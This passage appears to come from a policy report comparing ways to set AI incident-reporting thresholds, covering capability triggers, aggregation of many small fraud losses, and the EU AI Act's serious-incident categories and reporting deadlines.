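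A capability trigger with no dollar figure could cover any model able to break into a well-defended network without human help. It would apply before anyone lost money, and nobody would have to decide where one incident ended. Early versions of SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability", but according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, two of the harms in its definition still depended on $500 million of damage.

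A trigger based on a model's capabilities is much less useful for fraud. Almost any model that writes fluently can write a convincing lie, so the trigger would cover nearly every general-purpose model. Anthropic (2026) suggests that capabilities might eventually help decide which developers a federal law covers, but it recommends keeping a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's.

A lower reporting tier would also have to cover a scheme or a series of related attacks. If the law counts each $20,000 theft as a separate incident, a year-long fraud made up of such thefts falls below a $50 million threshold just as it falls below a $1 billion one.

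The number of reports depends on how developers group incidents. If Anthropic had reported each of its 832 banned accounts separately, it would have filed about 16 reports a week. Grouping accounts by campaign, or sending one list every three months, would be more manageable. The first threshold will probably be wrong, so it should be easy to change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that a federal law should let an agency adjust which incidents developers must report, because Congress can take years to update a statute.

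### The European approach

The EU requires reports of much smaller harms and doesn't set a sum of money. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank, lists the serious incidents in the AI Act. They include the death of one person, a serious cybersecurity breach, and serious harm to property. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act, sets the following deadlines for reports:

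| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under this approach, one serious harm is enough, so adding losses together matters much less. A developer could report the payroll attack as a serious breach without collecting 4,000 loss figures.

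The year-long fraud is still a difficult case. A $20,000 theft may be serious for the person who loses the money, but the categories don't specify how large a loss must be. They also have no rule for combining thousands of thefts that aren't serious individually. A developer could reasonably decide that none of the thefts qualifies, or that every one does.

The European approach also costs developers more because they must prepare for a wider range of incidents. But American companies that offer their models in the EU already have to do much of this work, so a lower reporting tier in the United States would add less to their costs than it otherwise would.
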